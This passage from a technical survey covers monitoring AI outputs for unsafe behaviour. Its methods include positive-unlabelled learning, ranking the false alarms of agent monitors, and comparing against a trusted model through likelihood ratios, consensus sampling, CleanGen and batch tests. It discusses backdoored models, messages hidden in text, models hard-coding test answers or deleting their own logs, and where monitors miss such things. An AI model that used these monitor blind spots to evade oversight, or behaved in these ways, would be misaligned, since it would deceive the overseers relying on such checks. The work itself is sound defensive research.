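The formula P(safe | x) = π p_S(x)/p_U(x) uses the distribution of all safe outputs, but a developer only has the safe outputs that someone has verified. These have the same distribution only if every safe output is equally likely to enter the reference set, which is Elkan and Noto's "selected completely at random" condition. Most PU methods assume this condition, but it rarely holds for AI outputs because some safe outputs are much easier to verify than others.

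### What biased verification does to the estimates

Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey of the field, describe the bias with a *propensity score* e(x), the probability that a safe output x gets a label. If c is the average of e(x) over all safe outputs, the reference set has the distribution

p_R(x) = [e(x)/c] · p_S(x).

If the safe examples are selected at random, e(x) = c for every x. Otherwise, a developer who uses p_R in place of p_S multiplies each output's estimated probability of being safe by e(x)/c.

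In the pool of 1,000 coding transcripts, 90% are safe. Suppose reviewers verify 60% of the safe documentation sessions, which are quick to read, 30% of the safe program changes, and only 10% of the safe edits to test files, which are slow to clear. The average c is then 38.8%.

| Transcript type | Share of all safe transcripts | Share of reference set | True P(safe) | Estimated P(safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
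| Writes documentation only | 30% | 46.4% | 1.00 | 1.55 |
| Changes only the program | 69% | 53.4% | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Edits a test file | 1% | 0.3% | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The ranking is still correct. Bekker and Davis show that this always holds when safe outputs that look more like unsafe ones are less likely to be labelled, which is roughly what happens when reviewers prefer easy cases. But the probabilities and the estimated safe share are wrong. The smallest ratio of pool share to reference share is now 0.27/0.464, or 0.58, so the developer would conclude that 42% of the pool is unsafe when the true figure is 10%.

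The ranking also fails if verification depends on something other than difficulty. *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (2023) gives the example of two kinds of positive in a ratio of 30 to 70 among the labelled examples and 80 to 20 in the unlabelled set. Suppose the first kind is safe work in Rust and the second is safe work in Python, which is over-represented among the labelled examples because most reviewers know Python. The estimate is then 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 times the true value for Rust transcripts and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 times the true value for Python transcripts. A Rust transcript that is certainly safe gets the same score as a Python transcript with an 11% chance of being safe. The way people search for examples can also bias the sample. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) mentions an expert who collects home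 pages by browsing the web, so that the sample depends on the route the expert takes.

A developer who knows e(x) can undo the bias by weighting each reference example by 1/e(x). Reviewers can help by drawing transcripts at random and recording both the ones they cleared and the ones they gave up on.

That correction is impossible when the reference set comes from traffic that a monitor has accepted. Every safe output that the monitor flags has a propensity of zero, and no weight can make up for missing examples.

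### Letting the safe outputs change

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, allow the safe outputs in the pool to differ completely from the reference set. In exchange, they need a second, earlier pool whose safe outputs the reference set does represent, and they assume that unsafe outputs have the same distribution in both pools. They also treat the safe shares of the two pools, π_old and π_new, as known. One of their methods has two steps:

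1. Train a PU classifier on the reference set and the earlier pool. It gives each output in that pool a probability σ(x) of being unsafe. Give the output the weight σ(x)/(1 − π_old), so that the weighted pool can stand in for a set of unsafe examples.
2. Train the final classifier on the new pool and the weighted earlier pool by minimising

R = |E_new[ℓ(x, safe)] − (1 − π_new) E_W[ℓ(x, safe)]| + (1 − π_new) E_W[ℓ(x, unsafe)],

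where E_W is the average over the weighted pool. This is the earlier risk estimator with safe and unsafe exchanged, and the absolute value prevents the overfitting that Kiryo and colleagues prevented with a maximum. The reference set no longer appears in the second step.

Suppose the earlier pool is the one with 90% safe transcripts and the reference set is a fair sample of its safe transcripts. The first step weights test edits, program changes and documentation in the proportions 0.85, 0.07 and 0. The weighted pool is then 51% test edits and 49% program changes, which matches the mix in the 100 unsafe transcripts.

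The developer now uses the model for database work. The new pool of 1,000 transcripts has 500 database migrations, all safe, 152 test edits, of which 102 are unsafe, and 348 program changes, of which 98 are unsafe. The safe share, π_new, is therefore 80%. The probability that a transcript of a given type is unsafe is (1 − π_new) times that type's share of the weighted pool, divided by its share of the new pool. This gives 0.2 × 0.51/0.152 = 0.67 for test edits, 0.28 for program changes and 0 for migrations, all of which are correct. Ordinary PU learning with the old reference set would give migrations a zero probability of being safe, because that set contains none.

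In one experiment on newsgroup posts, Hammoudeh and Lowd took the labelled positives and the positives in the new pool from entirely different groups. The two-step method misclassified 5.6% of new posts, compared with 35.3% for Kiryo and colleagues' non-negative method and 2.1% for a classifier trained on labels from the new pool. On a similar task without this difference, the two-step method had a slightly higher error rate than the non-negative method, 16.7% against 14.1%.

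They also tried a case where the assumption fails, by training on emails from a 2005 collection and testing on a 2007 one. Both the spam and the ordinary email had changed. Their method had an error of 25.1%, compared with 40.9% for the non-negative method. Guessing would have given 50%, since half of the test emails were spam, while a classifier trained on labels from the 2007 collection had an error of only 0.6%.

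### Whether unsafe outputs stay the same

In the spam study, the labelled class was spam, which changes quickly. Hammoudeh and Lowd could reasonably hope that ordinary email would change more slowly. When safe outputs are the labelled class, the assumption is that misbehaviour stays the same even if safe work changes. This is plausible for a short time if the same model misbehaves in familiar ways on new tasks. Even then, an edit to a test file in a database project contains different words from one in a web application, so the assumption depends on features that describe the misbehaviour rather than the project.

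The assumption is much less plausible when developers retrain the model or attackers adapt. Suppose 50 transcripts in the new pool show the model deleting its own logs, which it had never done before. Such transcripts don't occur in the weighted pool, so the method gives them zero probability of being unsafe, as it does for the migrations. Ordinary PU learning would have flagged both groups. The two-step method avoids false alarms on unfamiliar safe work by accepting everything unfamiliar, which is dangerous if the main worry is missing a new kind of misbehaviour.

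If the safe outputs stay the same and only the unsafe ones change, ordinary PU learning on the reference set and the new pool is enough. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that learning is impossible without further data or assumptions if both change arbitrarily. Confidence measures are one possible kind of further data, and *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) requires them for a small number of positive examples.

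The two-step method is also poorly suited to a monitor's alarms. The earlier pool would be the traffic the monitor passed, and the new pool would be its alarms. For the method to work, the unsafe outputs the monitor missed would have to resemble the ones it caught, even though the monitor flagged only the latter.

### False alarms from agent monitors

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools. Monitors that read agents' transcripts often raise alarms over safe ones. The pool contains only transcripts that the monitor flagged, and the reference set contains verified-safe transcripts that it passed. The aim is to rank the alarms so that reviewers find the false ones first.

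The evaluation covered four monitors (two versions of AgentDoG, Granite Guardian and StepGuard) on two benchmarks of agent transcripts. Each of the four settings had 40 reference transcripts.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Unlabelled alarms for training | Alarms to rank | False alarms among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | AgentDoG 1.5 (2B) | 249 | 56 | 30 (54%) |
| ATBench | Granite Guardian (2B) | 300 | 76 | 44 (58%) |
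| TraceSafe | AgentDoG (4B) | 949 | 269 | 122 (45%) |
| TraceSafe | StepGuard (4B) | 504 | 109 | 43 (39%) |

Of the 510 ranked alarms, 239 were false. The ranking network takes the monitor's internal representation h of each transcript and outputs a safety score f(h). Training also uses the features of the ranked alarms, but not their labels.

### Moving the references and protecting some alarms

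A plain PU classifier would learn to tell passed transcripts from flagged ones, which the monitor has already done. Yan and colleagues therefore shift the references towards the alarms. They first train a simple classifier to separate the two groups. Its boundary marks where the monitor's decisions change, not where safe behaviour ends. For each reference they find h̃, the nearest point on that boundary with the same task and the same vector length, and compute the score

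s_ref = (1 − λ) f(h) + λ f(h̃).

If f(h) = 2, f(h̃) = 1 and λ = 0.4, s_ref is 1.6. Training pushes s_ref above the scores of the alarms, so when λ is above zero, it also raises the scores of points near the boundary, where false alarms are likely to lie.

The weight λ is large only for references that already lie close to the boundary. It is also very sensitive to how well the task features separate references from alarms. If they do so with an AUROC of 0.98, λ can be at most about 0.37. At 0.97, λ is practically zero, so almost nothing is transferred.

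Training still pushes every alarm down, including the false ones. To reduce this, each alarm i gets a protection weight q between 0 and 1, and the loss becomes

Σ (1 − qᵢ) ℓᵢ / Σ (1 − qᵢ),

where ℓᵢ is the penalty for scoring alarm i too close to the references or above them. Alarms with high scores so far, or near the boundary, get more protection. The weights in each setting have to add up to a fixed total, the number of alarms times an estimated share ρ.

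Yan and colleagues calculate ρ much like the safe share in the previous section, by comparing how often alarms and references fall in the region that looks most like the references. ρ is between 1.0% and 2.4%, although 39% to 58% of the alarms are safe. They say that ρ does not estimate the share of false alarms, and the gap shows how little the passed transcripts resemble the false alarms. The protection weights add up to only 9 across all 510 alarms. Increasing the protection by multiplying ρ by 2, 4 and 8 steadily lowered average precision.

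### Distilling and refining the order

Networks trained from different random starting points put the alarms in different orders. Yan and colleagues train three such networks, convert each one's scores to ranks between 0 and 1, and take the median rank for each alarm. An alarm with ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 gets 0.8. They then train a single "student" network on pairs of alarms to reproduce the median order. A pair counts more if its two alarms are far apart in that order, and little if they are nearly tied.

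Three networks can agree because they share a bias, so the method multiplies the influence of the median order by the overlap between two of the networks and by the square of the average λ. If the references transfer badly to the alarms, the student learns mostly from the original loss and little from the other networks.

The last stage leaves the student unchanged and adjusts its ranking. It arranges the transcripts in a tree of groups and measures how strongly the references support each alarm's group, borrowing from the larger parent group where a small one has too few references. It also compares alarms from different groups and keeps a preference between two of them only if the broadest view and at least one narrower view agree on it. These comparisons produce a second ranking, r_str, and the final score is

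s = r_str + 0.2 c (r_str − r_stu),

where r_stu is the student's rank and c, between 0 and 1, is a prediction of how closely the three networks agree on the alarm. With r_stu = 0.60, r_str = 0.70 and c = 0.5, the score is 0.71. The final order is therefore mostly the second ranking, pushed a little further from the student's.

### How the ranking compares with chance

The study's main measure is average precision, or AUPRC. For each false alarm in the ranked list, it takes the share of alarms down to and including that one that are false, then averages these shares. If the only false alarms are in first and third place, the shares are 1 and 2/3 and the average precision is 0.83. A random order scores about the share of false alarms in the whole list, which averages 0.49 over the four settings, and slightly more when the list is short. AUROC here is the chance that a random false alarm ranks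 above a random genuine one.

The last two columns show how many false alarms reviewers find when they read the top 5% or 20% in each setting. Yan and colleagues averaged the results for trained networks over three runs.

| Ranking method | AUPRC | AUROC | False alarms in first 27 | False alarms in first 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | about 0.50 | 0.500 | 12.6 | 48.9 |
| Monitor's own score | 0.534 | 0.552 | 12.0 | 50.0 |
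| Non-negative PU estimator | 0.534 | 0.552 | 12.7 | 52.3 |
| One-class SVM on the references | 0.577 | 0.593 | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | 0.578 | 0.572 | 18.0 | 50.0 |
| PULDA, the best existing PU method tested | 0.592 | 0.594 | 17.0 | 53.3 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 0.644 | 0.617 | 22.7 | 65.0 |

Ranking alarms by the monitor's own score or by the standard PU estimator finds about as many false alarms as ranking them at random. The figures for the monitor's score are a little uncertain because, according to an appendix, complete scores were archived consistently only for the 20% budget. A one-class SVM fitted to 40 references does almost as well as PULDA, which also uses hundreds of unlabelled alarms. An unlabelled pool therefore adds little when the references are this unrepresentative and the method doesn't account for that.

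Modelling the bias directly didn't help either. SAR-EM, the method from *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018), estimates the propensity score along with the classifier, but its AUPRC was only 0.541. This would be expected if the false alarms have a propensity of zero.

The new method clearly beats chance at the top of the list. A random order would on average place 12.6 false alarms in the first 27 positions, with a standard deviation of about 2.5, and the method placed 22.7 there. The advantage shrinks further down the list. The AUROC is 0.617, so a genuine alarm still ranks above a false one in 38% of pairs.

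The results also differ widely between the benchmarks. On ATBench, the AUROC was 0.767 for AgentDoG and 0.626 for Granite Guardian. The overall average of 0.617 implies that the two TraceSafe settings average about 0.54, which is barely better than chance. These settings contain 378 of the 510 alarms. Their AUPRC averages about 0.52, compared with about 0.44 for a random order, so even there the first few alarms on the list are better than a random selection.

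Each component raised AUPRC, from 0.584 for the basic network to 0.604 with transfer and protection, 0.619 with distillation and 0.644 with the final refinement. The refinement raised AUROC by only 0.004, so most of its effect was near the top of the list. Increasing the number of references from 10 to 80 raised AUPRC from 0.593 to 0.665, about as much as all the components together. A developer with 40 references may therefore gain as much from verifying another 40 as from adding the distillation step.

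Qwen2.5-7B, which judged each transcript without references, produced one more false alarm than PULDA in the first 27. It is a small and fairly old model, and a stronger judge might match or outperform the new method.

### The larger test on 4,054 alarms

Yan and colleagues repeated the test on Agent-SafetyBench, where 638 (16%) of the 4,054 alarms from two monitors were false. AUPRC was 0.287 for their method, 0.244 for PULDA and 0.170 for the monitors' own scores, compared with about 0.18 for a random order. The top 5% of the ranking, about 203 alarms, contained 94 false alarms with their method and 66 with PULDA, compared with about 32 in a random order. The 95% interval for the improvement in AUPRC over PULDA was 0.031 to 0.056, so the gain in the smaller test is unlikely to have been luck.

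Part of this success could come from recognising the subject. Among alarms about misinformation, 54% were false, compared with 9% to 14% in the five other risk categories with enough alarms to analyse, so a ranking that put misinformation first would score well. But the method also did better than chance within every category. For harmful or vulnerable code, where 9% of alarms were false, its AUPRC was 0.294, compared with 0.277 for PULDA. For attacks on availability, its AUPRC was only 0.156, compared with about 0.10 for chance.

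### A review order, not a safety certificate

In the larger test, a developer who dismissed the top 203 alarms unread would have dismissed about 109 unsafe transcripts. Even in the top 1%, about nine of roughly 41 alarms were genuine. In the smaller test, where false alarms were much more common to begin with, four or five of the first 27 were genuine.

The scores are also relative to the other alarms in the batch, so some alarm always ranks as most likely to be safe, even if every alarm is genuine. Training does not set a score above which a transcript is probably safe, and with ρ at 1% to 2.4% the method has no usable estimate of how many alarms are safe. An unsafe transcript that resembles the references will also rank high. Yan and colleagues therefore keep every alarm active until a person has reviewed it.

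This order suits a team that wants to release wrongly blocked work or find out why its monitor raises false alarms. It puts the alarms most likely to be genuine last, so a team that wants to stop harm quickly should start from the end of the list.

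## Comparison with a trusted weaker model

A few hundred verified transcripts cannot cover every task. A trusted model, usually an older or smaller one, can answer any prompt the target model receives, so the developer always has a reference answer for the same task. It can also assign a probability to any output the target model writes. The developer can compare the two models' probabilities for an output, measure its similarity to answers sampled from the trusted model, or run a statistical test on a batch of outputs from each model.

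### The ratio of two probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Let q(y) be the probability that the target model writes output y in response to a given prompt, and p(y) the probability that the trusted model does. The detector's score is q(y)/p(y). Computing the score only requires the trusted model to read y, which is faster than writing its own answer.

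Suppose a reply has three tokens. The target model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so q(y) is 0.06. The trusted model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.002, so p(y) is 0.0004. The ratio q(y)/p(y) is 150, and all of it comes from the last token.

On its own, p(y) would be a poor score because it is tiny for any long output and depends heavily on how predictable the harmless parts are. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) demonstrates this with images. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave handwritten digits a higher probability than clothing, because digits have more empty background, and the AUROC for detecting digits was 0.091. A second model, trained on perturbed copies of the clothing pictures, captured mainly the background. Dividing the first model's probability by the second's cancelled the background's effect and raised the AUROC to 0.996.

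*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) describes several detectors as ratio tests of this kind that use a substitute for the unknown distribution of outliers. When a developer compares two language models, the target model is the substitute. If the trusted model's outputs had the same distribution as the target model's safe outputs, π p(y)/q(y) would be the probability that y is safe, as in PU learning.

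*Resultant* (2024) shows that dividing by a second model's probability widens the average gap between normal cases and outliers only if that model gives outliers a higher average log-probability than normal cases. Here, the target model would have to give its unsafe outputs a higher average log-probability than its safe ones. That is plausible for a model that keeps repeating one unsafe behavior, but less so for one whose unsafe outputs are long and varied.

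### A bound on accepted unsafe outputs

The ratio also gives a guarantee that the one-class and PU methods lack. Suppose the trusted model's total probability of writing something unsafe in response to a prompt is ε, and the developer accepts an output only if q(y) ≤ c·p(y). Adding up the target model's probabilities over all accepted unsafe outputs gives

Σ q(y) ≤ c Σ p(y) ≤ cε.

If ε is one in a million and c is 100, at most one in 10,000 of the target model's outputs is both unsafe and accepted. This bound holds even if the developer can't tell which outputs are unsafe. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) point out in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* that reading an output cannot reliably reveal some harms, such as a message hidden in ordinary text or a carefully planted security hole. But the model that produces such an output may give it a much higher probability than an ordinary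 model would.

The bound limits accepted unsafe outputs as a share of all the target model's outputs, not just those that users receive. If the rule rejects 99% of outputs and the developer keeps sampling until one passes, up to 1% of the outputs that reach users could be unsafe. The developer also has to know ε. To show with 95% confidence that ε is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million outputs, none of them unsafe, and the result may not hold for other prompts.

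Longer outputs cause more trouble because the per-token ratios multiply. If each of 500 tokens is 1% more likely under the target model, the ratio is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, so a rule with c = 100 rejects the output even though nothing in it is suspicious. At 2,000 tokens the ratio is about 440 million. Raising c that high would make the bound useless unless ε is below about two in a billion. In practice, some tokens are less likely under the target model, which partly offsets this growth, but the average log-ratio for outputs drawn from the target model is always positive unless the two models are identical.

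Dividing the log-ratio by the number of tokens would stop it from growing with length, but it would also hide isolated signs of trouble. If one token in a 500-token output is 145 times more likely under the target model and the rest are equally likely under both models, the average is the same as for the harmless drift of 1% per token. Dividing by length would also invalidate the bound on unsafe outputs.

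The comparison is also harder for models that reason before they answer, because the probability of the final answer is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, and this sum is too large to compute exactly. Comparing the reasoning and answer together avoids the sum, but there is much more text to compare.

### Checking one token at a time

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, apply the ratio to individual tokens to stop backdoored models from producing the attacker's content. Their method works as follows:

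1. The target model writes the next four tokens.
2. A reference model, which plays the part of the trusted model, reads them and gives each one a probability.
3. If the target model's probability for a token is at least 20 times the reference model's, the method discards that token and everything after it.
4. The reference model writes a replacement for the discarded token, and the target model continues from there.

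The table shows the results for five attacks on models with 7 billion parameters. Helpfulness is the score on MT-Bench, a set of questions with answers graded from 1 to 10.

| Attack | Success without CleanGen | Success with CleanGen | Helpfulness without | Helpfulness with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted opinions | 35% | 2% | 5.08 | 5.11 |
| Inserted code | 45% | 0% | 5.02 | 5.14 |
| Promotion of a brand | 20% | 0% | 6.10 | 6.09 |
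| Harmful replies, trigger spread over several turns | 65% | 2% | 6.31 | 6.30 |
| Harmful replies, trigger in one turn | 77% | 3% | 5.81 | 5.77 |

Writing took 1.3 times as long on average. The threshold did not have to be exactly 20, since attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time with any threshold from 5 to 50.

These figures measure prevention, and the method would need changes before it could raise alarms. Li and colleagues report that it replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens in answers to harmless prompts. At 4%, it would replace 20 tokens in a harmless 500-token answer, so an alarm triggered by any replacement would flag almost every long answer. Counting replacements would also be unreliable. In the code attack, the method replaced a smaller share of tokens when the trigger was present than when it was absent, because the attacker's code was one short print statement.

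A limit of 20 per token gives no useful bound on the whole output, because the ratios in a 500-token output could each be just below 20 and multiply to nearly 20⁵⁰⁰. The reference models had 7 or 13 billion parameters and were at least as large as the target models, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when the trusted model is much weaker.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues use probabilities to decide which output to release. With two models, their algorithm picks one at random, samples an output y from it, and accepts y with probability

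min{p(y), q(y)} / [½p(y) + ½q(y)].

If the algorithm rejects y, it tries again, and after R rejections it gives no answer. For an output with q(y) = 0.1 and p(y) = 0.001, the chance of acceptance is 0.001/0.0505, or about 2%, where 0.0505 is the mean of the two probabilities.

In each round, the chance of sampling y and accepting it is min{p(y), q(y)}, which is at most p(y). Over R rounds, the total probability of an unsafe output is therefore at most Rε. This bound has R in place of the earlier bound's c, but it covers everything the algorithm releases, because refusing to answer counts as safe. It also holds if the supposedly trusted model is unsafe and the target model is safe.

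With k models, at least s of which are safe, the algorithm divides the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k probabilities. Its risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, and the developer doesn't need to know which models those are. A hidden message can reveal at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer (2 bits for R = 3), but leaks add up over repeated questions.

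The algorithm answers more often when the safe models overlap more. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that never write the same thing. With three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the chance of no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9ᴿ, which is about 35% for 10 rounds and 4% for 30. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that overlap may shrink exponentially with the length of the output. They offer the option of multiplying the acceptance probability by 2ᴸ, capping the result at 1. This produces more answers but also multiplies the safety bound by 2ᴸ.

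Their image experiment used two ordinary sources and a third that hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never released a picture with a hidden number, whereas choosing a source at random would release one a third of the time. Consensus sampling gave no answer for 37% of prompts with R = 1 and for none with R = 4. This was an easy test, because the two ordinary sources were the same image model and therefore overlapped completely. The third source gave its own pictures a probability of 1 and all others 0, which made its pictures easy to reject.

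*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the algorithm by recording acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and using them to identify models that are unsafe to sample from on particular tasks. The extended algorithm is closer to a detector because it flags models that may need investigation.

### Similarity to answers sampled from the trusted model

A developer without access to probabilities can compare outputs by resampling:

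1. Give the trusted model the same prompt several times, for example 20.
2. Measure how similar the target model's output is to each of these answers.
3. Measure how similar the trusted answers are to one another.
4. Flag the output if it is much less similar to the trusted answers than they are to one another.

Comparison with a trusted model is difficult because two safe models also write differently. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured this by comparing answers to the same prompts from five chat models from different companies. On ROUGE-1, which measures overlap in individual words, two answers from the same model averaged 0.660 and two from different models averaged 0.499. On BERTScore, which compares meaning through embeddings, the averages were 0.482 and 0.220. A safe target output would therefore usually look different from the trusted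 model's answers.

A short harmful addition barely changes these scores. If a target output repeats a 200-word trusted answer and adds a three-word command that deletes a file, its ROUGE-1 with that answer is still 0.993, so it would look more normal than almost any honest answer.

Comparing what the answers do can be more informative. In the coding example, a developer could check whether any of 20 trusted answers edits the test file. But if the trusted model edits it for good reasons in 3% of sessions, there is a 54% chance that none of the 20 answers will include such an edit. Resampling therefore can't reliably distinguish behaviour that is uncommon for the trusted model from behaviour it never shows, whereas the probability the trusted model assigns to a single output can be measured even when it is one in a million.

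Resampling works best when there are few possible answers. Kalai and colleagues observe that if two models independently produce exactly the same output, the match is good evidence that the output is safe, even if one of the models is malicious. Exact matches almost never occur with essays or long programs, but they are common with yes-or-no decisions and may be common with chemical formulas.

### Statistical tests on batches

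Small differences that are invisible in one output may show up across hundreds. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, test whether two sets of answers to the same prompts come from the same distribution. Their statistic, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), is

average similarity within the first set + average similarity within the second set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

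The recommended similarity measure is the share of positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose the trusted model's two answers to a prompt match at 75% of positions, the target model's two answers also match at 75%, and answers from different models match at 25%. The MMD is then 0.75 + 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 1. If all the answers came from one model, the MMD would be close to 0. To see whether the MMD could be due to chance, the developer repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates it. An MMD larger than 95% of the shuffled values is significant at the 5% level.

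With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model's weights or watermarked its text. It also had a better than even chance of detecting that someone had fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the published weights.

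The test's sensitivity to compression is a disadvantage here, because compressing a model to save money is not a safety failure. The test also detected the substitution of one model for another 100% of the time, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where the rate was about 75%. A weaker trusted model is a different model from the target, so the test would nearly always report a difference. It makes more sense to compare a new version of the target model with an earlier version that reviewers have checked.

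*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) uses the test this way to compare unofficial resellers of language models with the official services. It cautions that passing does not prove that a reseller provides the official model, because the test covers only the outputs examined.

Batch tests are also poor at detecting rare failures. Suppose the target model's safe outputs have exactly the trusted model's distribution and a share 1 − π of its outputs is unsafe. The MMD between the models is then (1 − π)² times the MMD between safe and unsafe outputs. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, this factor is one ten-thousandth, and a batch of 250 would contain only two or three unsafe outputs. Even when the test detects a difference, it doesn't identify the outputs responsible.

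### Testing a chosen behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid much of the irrelevant variation by comparing only scores for one behaviour, such as toxicity. Each prompt goes to both models, and a scoring program rates the answers b and b′ between 0 and 1. The test then works like a series of bets that the two models' scores differ. It starts with a wealth of 1 and after each prompt multiplies it by

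[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^τ,

where φ is a small neural network trained on earlier prompts to predict how the scores differ, and τ is the size of difference that the developer tolerates. The test reports a change when the wealth reaches 20. If the models differ by no more than τ, the chance of this ever happening is at most 1/20, however long the test runs.

If φ(b) − φ(b′) were 0.2 on every prompt and τ were 0, the wealth would grow by 20% with each prompt and pass 20 after 17 prompts. With τ = 0.05, it would take 23.

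In experiments on toxicity, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training and saved 10 versions of each. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. When the test compared two runs of the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. To choose τ, they suggest measuring how much the scores change when only the sampling settings or the style of prompt change.

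A toxicity score is less sensitive to punctuation or favourite phrases than a comparison of whole texts. But the developer has to know which behaviour to measure, and Richter and colleagues note that some serious behaviours, such as deception, have no reliable score. Their test is also not designed to detect backdoors and other isolated changes that ordinary prompts don't reveal.

### When the target model is more capable

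The developer usually wants the target model because it can do things that the trusted model can't, but a comparison can flag these improvements as differences. In a translation experiment, Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B with Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model that translates much better (0.297 against 0.168 on a standard measure of translation quality). The test correctly reported a difference in nearly every run after only 100 samples, although the difference was an improvement.

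The rule limits accepted good outputs in the same way that it limits accepted unsafe ones. Suppose the trusted model solves a hard problem correctly once in 10,000 attempts and the target model solves it 90% of the time. With c = 100, correct solutions that pass the rule have a total probability of at most 100 × 0.0001, or 1%. In 100 attempts, the target model produces 90 correct solutions on average, and the detector must flag at least 89 of them. Raising c to 9,000 could allow the detector to accept them all, but would make the bound on unsafe outputs 90 times weaker.

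Kalai and colleagues consider this drawback unavoidable, because a model that is much better than the others could also be the malicious one. They mention Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST approved and that later turned out to contain a backdoor.

They suggest several ways to narrow the gap. Stronger models could write short hints and leave the small model to write the full answer, or they could check the small model's answer at the end. The developer could also compare the target model's output only with the small model's valid answers. For instance, if a program can verify mathematical proofs, the developer can replace p(y) with p(y)/p(V), the small model's probability of y among valid proofs, where p(V) is its chance of writing a valid proof.

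If p(V) is one in 10,000, this makes the ratio 10,000 times smaller, so a valid proof no longer looks suspicious just because it is hard. But the trusted model's valid proofs may be unsafe more often than its outputs overall. For example, if ε is one in a million overall and all the trusted model's unsafe outputs are valid proofs, then 1% of its valid proofs are unsafe. The method works only if the trusted model's valid outputs are about as safe as its outputs in general.

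### Model style as a confounder

A classifier trained with the trusted model's outputs as safe examples and the target model's outputs as the pool would probably learn to recognise the two models' styles. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of five chat models wrote a text, and the classifiers were right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For pairs of these models, accuracy was between 97.2% and 99.9%. The prompts were ordinary, so unsafe content did not distinguish the texts.

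In PU learning, such a classifier would give almost every target output a near-zero probability of being safe. Its score for separating the reference set from the pool could still be excellent, which would be misleading.

Texts from different models can still be told apart after the most visible differences are removed. In a test with four smaller models, Sun and colleagues asked for answers of at most 100 words, and accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. When they asked for plain text without lists or bold type, it was still 91.4%. Shuffling the words had little effect, which means that much of the signal comes from word choice. Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the texts.

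Choosing a trusted model from the same family as the target helps because their outputs are harder to tell apart. Classifiers distinguished two sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model with 63.1% to 85.5% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. Different sampling settings for one model were even harder to tell apart, with at most 59.6% accuracy. The best comparison is therefore between verified and unverified outputs of the target model itself, which again requires a reference set. Even a small set is useful as a check, because a classifier that flags most verified-safe target outputs has probably learned the target model's style.

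Another option is to fine-tune the trusted model on verified outputs from the target model. Sun and colleagues found that models trained on another model's text can inherit many of its idiosyncrasies, so fine-tuning should reduce the difference in style between the two models. But any unsafe example that reviewers missed would also influence the trusted model.

### Flaws that both models share

An output can be unsafe even when the ratio is near 1, which means only that both models would write it with similar probability. If the trusted model includes a certain security hole in 20% of the programs it writes for a prompt, ε is at least 0.2 for that prompt, and the bound is useless once c reaches 5. Both models may have learned the same insecure pattern from public code. Sun and colleagues note that language models' training sets overlap heavily and often include the same web pages and programming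 forums.

In the coding example, a trusted model that solves the exercises honestly may give the 20 programs with hard-coded answers a low probability. The ratio would then reveal hard-coding that is difficult to see in the text. But a weaker model that can't solve the exercises may also hard-code the expected answers, which would bring the ratio close to 1 for the outputs the developer wants to find.

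Models can also agree with each other but differ from human judgement. *Machine individuality* (2026) examined ten models' ratings of words and found that shared judgements accounted for 32.1% of the variation, more than any other source. Yet the models' ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.48 to 0.67. Rating words is very different from making safety decisions, but these results show that models can have common tendencies that people don't share.

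An attack may also work on both models. Li and colleagues tested CleanGen with reference models that contained a different attacker's backdoor, and attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. They expect the method might fail if both models have the same backdoor, but they did not test this. Kalai and colleagues are more optimistic about defending against backdoors than jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in several models, while some jailbreaks already work on many models.

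A trusted model closely related to the target model produces fewer false alarms about style than one from another company, because its ordinary outputs are more similar to the target's. However, it is also more likely to share the target's flaws.

### Why statistical closeness may not prevent bad behaviour

Developers also use probability ratios during training. They reward the target model for good outputs but penalise it for moving away from an earlier model. They measure this movement by the *KL divergence*, the average of log[q(y)/p(y)] over the target model's outputs. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty may not prevent bad behaviour if the earlier model is only an imitation of people the developer trusts.

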